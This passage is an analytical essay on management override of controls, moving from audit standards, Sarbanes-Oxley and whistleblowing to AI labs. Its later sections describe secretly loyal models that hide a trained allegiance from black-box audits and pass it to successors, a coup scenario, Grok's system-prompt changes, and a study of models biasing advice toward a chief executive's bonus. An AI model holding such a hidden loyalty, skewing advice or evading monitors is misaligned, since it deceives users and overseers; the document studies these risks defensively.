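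The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) describes the changes. The table compares the old and new positions, and the quotations come from the revised standard.

| Subject | Before | ISA 240 (Revised) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuineness of documents | Auditors could accept documents as genuine unless they had reason not to | The sentence is gone; auditors must still investigate a document that "may not be authentic" |
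| Managers' honesty | The text referred to auditors' past beliefs about it | The reference is gone; auditors must stay sceptical "throughout the audit" |
| Choice of evidence | The fraud standard had no specific rule | Auditors must work "in a manner that is not biased" for or against managers' claims |
| Past estimates | Auditors reviewed them when responding to risks | Auditors review them earlier, "to assist in identifying and assessing" the risks |
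| Channels for reporting fraud | Auditors did not have to study them | Auditors must "obtain an understanding" of any whistleblower programme |
| End of the audit | Only a general standard required a final evaluation | Auditors must evaluate whether their fraud assessments "remain appropriate" |

The first change caused the sharpest disagreement. Accounting firms feared that deleting the sentence would suggest a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators wanted the IAASB to delete a similar sentence from its general auditing standard too, but the board left that to another project. Since that sentence remains in the general standard and auditors still don't have to search for forgeries, the deletion changes the standard's emphasis more than it changes what auditors do.

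Critics also defended the old reference to managers' honesty because it reminded auditors to set aside the trust they had built up. The IAASB thought the reference could distract auditors from the circumstances of the current audit. It also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset", to avoid blurring the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic one.

ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to treat the risk of management override as one that affects the accounts as a whole, "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of how large it is. They must also consider whether it affects particular figures. If managers' bonuses depend on profit, for example, auditors may need to look harder for missing expenses. They must also obtain evidence about "the completeness of the population of journal entries", which the PCAOB expects too.

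The guidance accompanying these rules covers newer methods of override, such as changing a program's logic or using a shared login to hide who did something. It lists switched-off audit logs as a possible sign of fraud. Auditors should ordinarily treat even a small fraud by a senior manager as material, because it may cast doubt on the integrity of the people responsible for the controls. The guidance also warns that override is easier when one person dominates management, although that person's approval of every payment may reduce employee fraud.

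### How well the procedures work

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) reports that the regulator's staff continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in auditors' testing of journal entries, and describes the common ones at firms that audit smaller public companies. Some auditors did not check that the list of entries was complete. Others identified entries that met their own criteria for possible fraud, then tested only some or none of them without a good reason. In the example of the 400 flagged entries, testing only 40 cuts the chance of reaching a false one from 100% to 41% at best.

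The staff do not give a failure rate, so it is unclear how common these lapses are. They describe remedies some firms use, such as software that checks the list for completeness and a rule that auditors consult colleagues before leaving flagged entries untested. The problem has persisted at least in audits of brokers and dealers. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the PCAOB reviewed 103 such audits in 2025. Deficiency rates fell overall, but journal entries were still among the three areas with the most deficiencies.

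Inspection results for the largest audit firms have improved. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in the 2022 and 2023 cycles. In 2025 they found such deficiencies in six of 64 PricewaterhouseCoopers audits, or about 9%, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. But by then the PCAOB had replaced most of its board and changed its inspection programme, so the later inspections may have been more lenient. The figures also cover all kinds of audit work, so they are weak evidence about override.

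A serious deficiency means that the auditor did not have enough evidence for her opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspections also measure whether auditors follow the procedures, not whether the procedures catch executives. The median fraud in Beasley and colleagues' later study lasted 24 months, so a typical one probably got past at least one annual audit. But many of those frauds began before the PCAOB existed, so they are a poor test of its current rules.

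The PCAOB accepts that "a properly planned and performed audit may not detect a material misstatement" resulting from fraud. False evidence can look genuine, and procedures that find errors may not find deception. ISA 240 (Revised) adds that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees. These limits are real, but a careless auditor can use them as an excuse. Some commenters on the draft wanted the IAASB to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The IAASB refused because auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The revised standard also says that the limits of an audit do not justify accepting unpersuasive evidence.

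## Checks that do not report to the chief executive

A company can replace an auditor who reports a false entry. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client at around the same time, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed in another way. For most of that period, managers chose the company's auditor, so an executive could help remove an auditor who had exposed him.

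People are in a stronger position to object to an override if they report to someone the chief executive does not manage. Inside a company, this is usually the audit committee. Regulators, journalists and investors can also act without the chief executive's permission, and an employee can take evidence to them.

### Six actions for audit committees

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published guidance for audit committees on this problem, *Management override of internal controls* (2005, updated 2016). Its subtitle calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Management Override Of Internal Controls, Whistleblower Issues* lists the six actions the guidance recommends. The right-hand column applies them, with hindsight, to Enron and WorldCom.

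| Recommended action | What directors might have done |
|---|---|
| Stay sceptical | Ask how WorldCom's line costs could stay at 42% of revenue while it was paying for lines it did not use |
| Understand the business better | Work out what Talon could pay Enron if Enron's own shares fell |
| Brainstorm about fraud risks | Discuss, with no managers present, how a finance chief could create a profit if nobody stopped him |
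| Use the code of conduct to judge the company's culture | Ask who at Enron had received exceptions to the code, and who had ignored it |
| Make sure there is a strong whistleblower programme | Give Steven Brabbs, the finance director in Britain, a way to reach WorldCom's directors |
| Build a broad network of information | Meet Enron's treasurer alone, and hear the concerns he took only to Jeffrey Skilling |

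Scepticism and brainstorming help directors ask better questions, but a finance chief can prepare good answers. A whistleblower programme and a wider network of contacts are more useful against override because they give directors information that the finance chief has not edited. The Journal of Accountancy's *How Audit Committees Can Deter Fraud* reports that 57% of audit committees met employees outside the executive suite in 2015. It also cites a recommendation that hotlines go directly to committee members.

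John Morrow, a vice president of the AICPA, called a hotline "the No. 1 method for catching fraud at the management level". The ACFE's survey gives some support to hotlines in general, since the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. But employees and middle managers committed most of those frauds.

A hotline that goes directly to the committee could make a scheme harder to hide. In the earlier model of helpers, an executive who could suppress three reports out of four had a 60% chance of keeping a scheme with ten helpers hidden. If the hotline bypasses him and he can suppress only one report in four, the chance falls to 20%. The hotline does much less against an executive who picked his helpers, because they would seldom report anything.

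### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already required some of what the AICPA later recommended. Each of the following sections of the Act makes a particular kind of override harder but still relies on somebody to act.

| Section | Main rule | Override it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Hiding records from the auditor | Directors who will side with the auditor |
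| 301 | The committee takes complaints, including anonymous ones from employees | Ordering staff to make false entries | Staff who recognise the fraud and trust the channel |
| 302 and 906 | The chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts | Leaving the falsification to subordinates | Proof of what the executives knew |
| 303 | Nobody may mislead or coerce the auditor on an executive's behalf | False documents and explanations | Someone who discovers the deception |
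| 404 | Managers assess the controls, and at larger companies the auditor does too | Entries and deals that skip normal approval | A thorough auditor |
| 806 | Companies may not punish employees who report fraud | Threats that keep helpers quiet | Employees who will risk a long dispute |

Section 301 makes the audit committee "directly responsible" for the auditor, according to the text of the Act published by the Department of Labor. The committee settles any disagreement between the auditor and management over financial reporting, and it can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. Stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these rules.

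Section 301 would have made the audit committee an obvious place for Arthur Andersen to report WorldCom's refusal to open its ledger, but Andersen could already have told the committee and did not. Other sections remove some of the reasons an auditor might stay silent. An audit firm may no longer do its client's internal auditing, as Andersen did for Enron, and its lead partner has to leave the client's audit after five years. The firm also has to tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with managers and which one it preferred, which makes it harder for a finance chief to settle a biased estimate privately with the auditor.

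The Act requires the committee's complaints channel to offer anonymity only to employees, although customers supplied 21% of the tips in the ACFE's cases and vendors 11%. A company has good reason to open its hotline to customers and vendors as well, because an executive has less power over them than over his staff.

Section 302 makes it harder for a chief executive to blame his subordinates. He and the finance chief must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have recently evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud by managers, however small. Section 906 makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false report, with up to 20 years in prison if the executive does so wilfully.

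The certification rules therefore give an honest chief executive a strong reason to ask how his finance chief arrived at a figure, but a dishonest one can still sign a false statement. WorldCom's executives did so when they assured Andersen, their auditor, every quarter that it had seen all the records. Prosecutors must also prove that the chief executive knew the statement was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the rules, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

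Section 304 applies without a criminal conviction. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling its shares, in the 12 months after it issued the false figures. Nothing in the text limits this to their own misconduct. The threat of repayment weakens the motive to override controls for personal gain, but not the wish to save a failing company.

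Section 303 would cover the altered revenue report that WorldCom gave Andersen. It also applies to people acting under an executive's direction, so an accountant who is ordered to mislead an auditor has a legal reason to refuse. Only the SEC can enforce it in civil court, and the SEC has to learn of the deception first.

The auditor's opinion is the part of section 404 that is useful against override, because managers write the other assessment themselves. None of the opinions that Beasley and colleagues examined gave early warning of a fraud.

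Section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. According to PolicyRisk's *§1514A Civil Action to Protect Against Retaliation in Fraud Cases* (2026), employers may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass employees for making such reports. Protecting reasonable belief matters because an employee seldom sees the whole scheme, as at WorldCom, where each group saw only its own accounts.

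The protection applies to companies that have registered securities or file reports with the SEC, and to their subsidiaries, according to *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a copy of the section on the website of OSHA, the labour agency that handles complaints. Most private companies are not covered, so the employees who objected at Theranos could not have counted on it. Even at a public company, an employee usually has to lose her job or suffer some other harm before she has grounds for a complaint.

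### Who exposes fraud

To find out who exposes fraud, Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that looked frivolous. This left 216 cases at companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had started the process that exposed the fraud, and excluded the cases in which the company's own governance had started it. The table covers the remaining 152.

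| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers for shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes protecting investors from false accounts, together exposed fewer than one case in five. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. The researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, who had taken her concerns to the chief executive.

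These frauds were alleged, since the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some journalists, so the figure for employees could be too low. More importantly, the study does not measure how well audit committees catch fraud, because a committee that catches one early may stop it before the public hears of it, which would keep the case out of the sample.

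In the ACFE's cases, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit did, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

Employees come across fraud in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. But reporting it is so risky that it is surprising anyone does. Of the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said that they had been fired, that they had quit under pressure or that their duties had changed significantly. That group is small, and some of its members may have had other quarrels with their employer. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identity.

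Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

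Large rewards could also encourage false accusations, but a smaller share of lawsuits turned out to be frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Dyck and colleagues (2010) therefore proposed extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Later that year Congress did something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Rewards may work better against override than protection from retaliation alone, because an executive's main power over his helpers is control of their careers.

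Executives have less power over journalists but can still pressure them. When *Fortune* was preparing a critical article on Enron, Skilling called the reporter unethical, three executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong, and Kenneth Lay phoned the managing editor. *Fortune* published the article anyway. In the study, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed ten of the 11 frauds uncovered by daily newspapers, perhaps because a smaller paper cannot afford to lose a large advertiser.

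### Whether the Act reduced fraud

Nobody has shown convincingly how much fraud the Act prevented. The Center for Audit Quality's *The Fraud Resistant Organization* (2019) says the Act "helped deter and detect fraud", but this is an assertion rather than the result of a study, and the Center represents audit firms, which earn fees from work the Act requires.

The evidence that detection changed is better. In an early version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues (2007) found that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35% of cases before the Act and slightly over 50% after it. In the 2009 manuscript, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. The researchers found no sign that the Act's protection for employees had an effect.

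They link the auditors' improvement to SAS No. 99, a new auditing standard on fraud that took effect at about the same time and later became the basis of the PCAOB's *AS 2401*. Andersen's collapse may also have frightened the other firms. The data end in 2004, so they cover only the first two years of the new rules.

Even a good count of exposed frauds would not settle the matter, because the count depends on both how much fraud occurs and how likely it is to be detected. If a reform cut the number of frauds from 100 to 80 but raised the share exposed from a third to a half, the count would rise from 33 to 40 and the reform would look like a failure. The Act also covered most public companies at about the same time, so researchers had few similar companies outside it for comparison.

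The main objection to the Act is its cost, especially that of section 404. Documenting and testing controls takes a minimum amount of work at any company, so it uses a larger share of a small company's revenue. Congress accepted part of this objection in 2010, when it permanently exempted smaller public companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls.

Defenders of the Act reply that fraud costs much more than compliance. Fines and settlements in Dyck and colleagues' cases had a median of $34 million but a mean of $198 million, because a few cases, such as Enron, were enormous. If an average fraud does $198 million of harm, a large company's spending of $2 million a year on compliance would pay for itself by lowering the chance that a fraud begins in a given year by about one percentage point.

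That is a plausible but demanding target. If 10% of large companies are committing fraud at any time and a typical fraud lasts two years, about 5% start one each year, so the Act would have to prevent a fifth of new frauds. At the median of $34 million, it would have to prevent more frauds than there are. The defence therefore depends on the Act preventing very large frauds, and it is much weaker for small companies. Fines and settlements are a rough measure of harm, because they leave out damage to a company's reputation but include some money that only moves from one group of shareholders to another.

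### What directors hear and who elects them

An audit committee can hire its own investigators, but it has to suspect something first, and most of what it knows comes from managers. Section 302 requires executives to tell the committee about fraud by managers, so a chief executive who overrides the controls is supposed to report himself.

Even after someone has found a fraud, the news often stays with management. Respondents to the ACFE's survey said management learned of the discovery in 64% of cases, the board in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%. Many of these cases were small thefts that a board did not need to hear about, and some organisations had no independent audit committee. But a committee that hears only what managers consider important will have difficulty learning about fraud by those managers.

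The legal definition of independence excludes people who take other fees from the company or are affiliated with it, but a director can meet it and still be the chief executive's friend or owe her seat to him. Beasley and colleagues found little difference in the formal features of boards between companies with fraud and similar companies without it.

A founder who controls the shareholder vote can decide who sits on the board and replace a director who challenges her. If the company is listed, its audit committee must still be legally independent, but a private company may not need an independent audit committee. An employee who reports the founder to a private company's board is complaining to people who hold their seats because of her. To reach someone who doesn't owe their position to her, the employee has to go outside the company, as Tyler Shultz found at Theranos.

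## What override by an AI lab's leadership would be

Only some of what an AI lab's leaders might do to a model would count as management override. The leaders decide what the model is for, and they can often change that purpose without breaking any law. An engineer who objects to how they have had a model trained may therefore have no broken rule to cite, whereas an employee who takes evidence of false accounts to a regulator can name the accounting rule her employer broke.

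### The training pipeline

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to users. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the lab rewards the answers it prefers, which shapes the model's manner, what it refuses to do and its slant on particular subjects. The table lists the main steps, with an approval that a careful lab might require at each.

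| Step | What happens | Approval it might need |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Staff gather, buy, commission or generate text | Someone other than the collector confirms where it came from |
| Setting objectives | Leaders and researchers write down how the model should behave | A named committee adopts the document and dates every change |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns, at great expense | A senior officer approves the data, code and budget before the run starts |
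| Post-training | Staff reward answers that fit the objectives | A second team confirms that the rewards match the objectives |
| Testing | Staff measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves | Testers who did not train the model sign the results |
| Release | The lab uses the model internally or sells access to it | A safety committee decides whether the results justify release |
| Updates | Staff retrain the model or change its instructions | The same people approve the change as approved the original |

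Even the first step, collecting training data, involves many suppliers. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models on public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that would have severe or lasting effects if a lab got them wrong. These include approving a costly pre-training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model, and weakening oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior people still make these decisions.

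A lab's chief executive is better placed to override controls than the department head who ordered the $40,000 machine but could not pay for it herself. He may approve the training run himself, and everyone who prepares, starts and tests it works for him.

### Three things a leader might do

Suppose a lab's founder also owns a chain of private clinics. One of the lab's written objectives is for its chatbot to give impartial health advice, but the founder wants it to recommend her clinics.

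She could make the change openly. She would propose it, the committee would adopt it, and the lab would tell its users. Many users would object, and some might leave, but she would not have overruled any procedure or hidden anything. If she skipped a review one weekend to fix a dangerous fault and recorded why, that would be management intervention.

She could instead secretly depart from what the committee approved. The written objectives stay the same, but she has an engineer train the model to favour her clinics, and the lab's records don't mention it. This is management override in COSO's sense. Someone with full access to the records and computers could in principle detect it by comparing the approved training with the actual training.

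A rule change for an illegitimate purpose is harder to catch. Here the founder asks the committee to adopt a rule that the chatbot should prefer clinics meeting a certain technical standard, without mentioning that only her own clinics meet it. The committee agrees, and the engineers follow the new rule exactly. Comparing the approved training with the actual training would reveal no discrepancy. COSO's definition of override also fits poorly, because she has changed the procedure instead of overruling it. WorldCom did something similar when it shortened the wait before it could release an accrual.

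### Why the line is harder to draw than in accounting

Accounting rules come from outside the company, and an accountant who has never worked there can apply them. Under those rules, WorldCom's line costs were still expenses when Scott Sullivan recorded them as assets. A model's goals have no accepted standard of this kind. A lab's leaders may lawfully make a model cautious or blunt, have it promote the lab's own products, or tell it to avoid politics.

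Such a standard would be difficult to write. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people want AI systems to follow laws, social norms, instructions and morality, which often conflict and are all matters of degree. An institution's leaders also have some legitimate authority over the systems it uses. In one of the paper's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the lab that these would harm productivity. The lab makes this decision openly and for a respectable business reason, but the decision also gives the managers a workforce that would later carry out an unethical order as long as it was legal.

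In extreme cases, the law is enough to show that a model's purpose is illegitimate. A model built to defraud its users is one example, no matter who approved it. In other cases, the best available test is whether the training matches the lab's own written objectives. A lab that promises impartial advice but trains its model to favour certain clinics has misled its customers, even if favouring those clinics is legal.

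Leaders can weaken this test by rewriting the objectives or by keeping them vague. If a lab's only stated goal is that its model should be "helpful", almost any training is consistent with it, and even a covert departure is hard to identify. Theranos had the same problem when it ran quality-control checks without criteria for failure.

Motives are also harder to classify. A leader who thinks a model is politically biased may order a correction in good faith. Critics may see the same order as an attempt to introduce a bias, and neither side has a rulebook that would settle the disagreement.

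### The changes to Grok

The closest documented cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Most of them concern Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that xAI puts ahead of each conversation. Changing a prompt differs from training, which changes the model's weights, and nobody can read those as text. A prompt takes effect immediately, anyone who obtains it can read it, and the company can delete it in minutes.

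In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up a debunked theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* recalls that the company attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt. xAI then published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and added 24-hour monitoring and further review.

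According to xAI, both changes were made covertly and broke its rules. Neither is known to be a case of management override, because the company blamed a subordinate for the February change and did not publicly name anyone for the May one. The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, which is a reason to ask who wanted it but does not show that Musk did.

The remedies make sense against an employee acting alone, but they are weaker against Musk because the reviewers and monitors work for him. Publishing the prompts helps more because outsiders can see when the text changes, though they still have to trust that xAI is using the published version and has not changed anything else.

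In July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Under the company's updated public prompts, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it did not need to repeat this to the user. Grok later posted antisemitic claims and praised Adolf Hitler. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion article, acknowledges that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular instruction, because Grok's replies to the same question vary, and that xAI may have made other changes privately. The decision to change the public prompts was open, since Musk, the company's owner, had announced the update and anyone could read the text, but users who saw only Grok's replies would not have known about the instruction.

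The same month, Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who made it. If so, a model can favour its maker's leader without anyone ordering it to. Biased answers alone are therefore weak evidence of override, just as a wrong estimate is weak evidence of false accounting.

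In February 2026, the Greek news site Liberal.gr relayed a report from The Verge citing two former xAI employees. One of them said that Musk was actively trying to make the model less restrained because he sees safety as censorship. The claim is anonymous and third-hand, and former employees may have grievances. Even if it is accurate, an owner who pushes for a less restrained product is using his authority over its design. It would become override if he had staff secretly skip a review that xAI's rules still required.

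The Grok cases are only indirect evidence about training. One person can change a prompt, whereas retraining a large model normally takes more people and time. But the effects of a changed prompt appear at once, and Grok's users noticed them. A change made in training might be harder to notice.

### Secret loyalties

The most serious version of a covert departure is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, include AI company executives among the people such a model might serve. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, specifies that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, so Grok 4's habit would not qualify if xAI's explanation is right.

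A model's secret loyalty can be narrow, such as one fixed response to one cue, or broad, in which case the model would judge for itself when and how it could help the person it serves.

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario that ends in a coup. A chief executive replaces his employees with AI systems that openly obey him. He tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no other human knows. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Governments and armed forces eventually adopt the successors, which he uses to seize power.

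This is a scenario with no probability attached, and it depends on AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the researchers published it. They conceded that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult at the time, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train openly available models to have loyalties that go undetected in black-box auditing, where testers can question a model but not examine its inner workings. Those experiments don't show that an executive could keep a loyalty hidden through years of a lab's normal work.

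*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay that takes the threat seriously, contains some of the best objections to it. Three conditions, each of which could fail, must all hold for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe: the training must produce the loyalty its author intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to help.

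- The training could misfire. In one experiment, researchers trained models on nothing but insecure computer code, and the models became hostile in unrelated conversations. A loyalty that spread in this way would give itself away. However, two studies of deliberately trained loyalties found no such spread.
- Later training could erase the loyalty. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each new generation of models, a figure invented for illustration, it would have only a 33% chance of surviving five.
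- Rival labs' models could check the suspect model's work, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This fails if one lab gets far ahead of the others, which the essay considers more likely than not.
- Investigators could test for loyalty to particular people. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training counts.
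- An executive who used AI systems to do the work would have to tell them what he wanted, and a log of his messages could expose him.

The argument about logs is weaker when the suspect runs the lab. Somebody has to read the chief executive's messages and be able to act on them, and the essay notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring. It also argues that a lab needs to catch each offender only once, because he would then lose his job or his access. But if the chief executive is a founder who controls the company, there may be nobody inside it who can dismiss him.

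A coup by secretly loyal models therefore looks unlikely with today's systems, though it would become easier if AI took over more of a lab's work. Smaller abuses depend on far fewer conditions. For example, a model could make the lab's leader money by quietly recommending his other businesses, which wouldn't require military support.

### Records, delay and recall

Training can leave much better records than the Post-it notes at WorldCom. A lab's computers can log which data and code went into a run, who started it and what changed afterwards. But employees administer those logs, and outsiders see little of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs have commercial reasons for this secrecy, and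 publishing the details could help others build dangerous models.

Training records are also harder to interpret than accounting records. An accountant can calculate exactly how much a false entry of $771 million adds to profit, but researchers have no comparably reliable way to predict from a set of training examples how a model will behave in every situation. So an honest reviewer could read the complete record of a training run and still miss its effect on the model.

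Harm from a changed model may take longer to appear than harm from accounting fraud. WorldCom had to make new false entries every quarter, and each one gave somebody another chance to object. A bias in a model might have no effect until a user asked about the relevant subject, and the leader would not need to repeat the order in the meantime. The leader would have less of this advantage if routine retraining weakened the bias, because he would then have to renew it.

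Whether a lab can undo the damage depends on how it released the model. If the model runs only on computers the lab controls, the lab can withdraw it from every user at once, which is quicker than correcting several years of accounts. If the lab has published the weights, it cannot recall other people's copies. If the lab used the model to help train later ones, those would need checking too. Withdrawing a model also does not reverse the decisions people made on its advice, just as Theranos could void its test results but could not undo the treatment patients had already received.

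### Fewer human helpers

Sullivan needed accountants' help, and several of them refused, kept emails or later talked to investigators. A lab leader may need fewer people as AI does more of the research. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson makes a similar point about heads of state, who now need justifications that their supporters will accept. They could do without these justifications if AI systems replaced the supporters.

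Anthropic reported in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

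In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 that month. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These monitors may catch an agent that misbehaves, but they are less obviously useful if the agent is following the chief executive's instructions, especially if his subordinates decide what the monitors look for.

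Anthropic produced these figures itself, building the index from internal documents such as Slack messages and using its own models to rate the work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, so it is hard to tell whether other labs are similar.

An outside review partly supports this account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was a large part of the reason. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements and that Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. According to ETV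 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic had also written in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was much weaker at choosing goals than at running experiments.

So a leader who wanted to make a covert change today would probably still need skilled people. But AI is taking over routine work first, and routine work gave WorldCom's accountants a chance to notice something wrong. In the earlier model of helpers, reducing the number of hand-picked helpers an executive needs from ten to two raises his chance of staying hidden from 82% to 96%.

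That calculation assumes AI systems never report anyone, which may be too pessimistic. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether reporting to a chief executive affects a model's advice. They asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut certain investments. In some trials, the company was about to fall just short of the profit target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and a cut would have closed the gap. All the instructions told the model to be objective. They differed mainly in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

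When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive moved their recommendations 8.1 points towards a full cut on a 100-point scale, while those that reported to the auditor moved 4.3 points. The 3.8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), though the evidence was stronger when the researchers combined the auditor and board groups (p = 0.027). When the investment did not affect the bonus, the researchers detected no such shift. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect even when they reported to the chief executive. The models were older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and advising a spending cut is very different from obeying an order to falsify something. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI helpers are neutral by default, but it does not show that they would take part in an override.

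A lab could train its AI systems to refuse improper orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that research systems refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Some of WorldCom's staff feared for their jobs or immigration status, which such a system would not. But copies of one model are likely to react to an order in the same way. If ten copies all make the same choice and have a 20% chance of reporting a scheme, the scheme has an 80% chance of staying hidden, the same as with a single helper. Because the refusal comes from training, a leader who can override the controls on training may also be able to remove it.

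## Applying audit procedures to model training

To detect management override, auditors compare what managers tell them with other evidence. Most of their procedures have a counterpart at an AI lab, where an auditor would check that staff had trained a model only in the ways the lab had approved. Researchers have already proposed some of these counterparts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests tests for a lab's own auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside auditors could check. The last column of the table shows which counterparts come from these papers and which are only analogies with accounting.

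| Audit procedure | Counterpart in model training | Origin of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Testing journal entries | Reviewing changes to data, objectives and training code | Proposal by Gomez and colleagues for training code; analogy for objectives |
| Reviewing past estimates | Comparing earlier safety judgements with later results | Analogy |
| Evaluating unusual transactions | Asking about training runs and special-purpose models outside the normal plan | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues to look for undisclosed runs; analogy for asking about their purpose |
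| Getting confirmation from outsiders | Comparing the lab's records with records its leaders do not control | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues for computing power; analogy for suppliers' invoices |

### Changes to data, objectives and code

Software developers normally keep a version history, which records who changed which line of code and when. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors search the history of a lab's training code and settings for unauthorised or undocumented changes. They also want labs to record where training data came from and what staff did to it. An auditor could similarly check that the right committee had approved each new version of the lab's written objectives.

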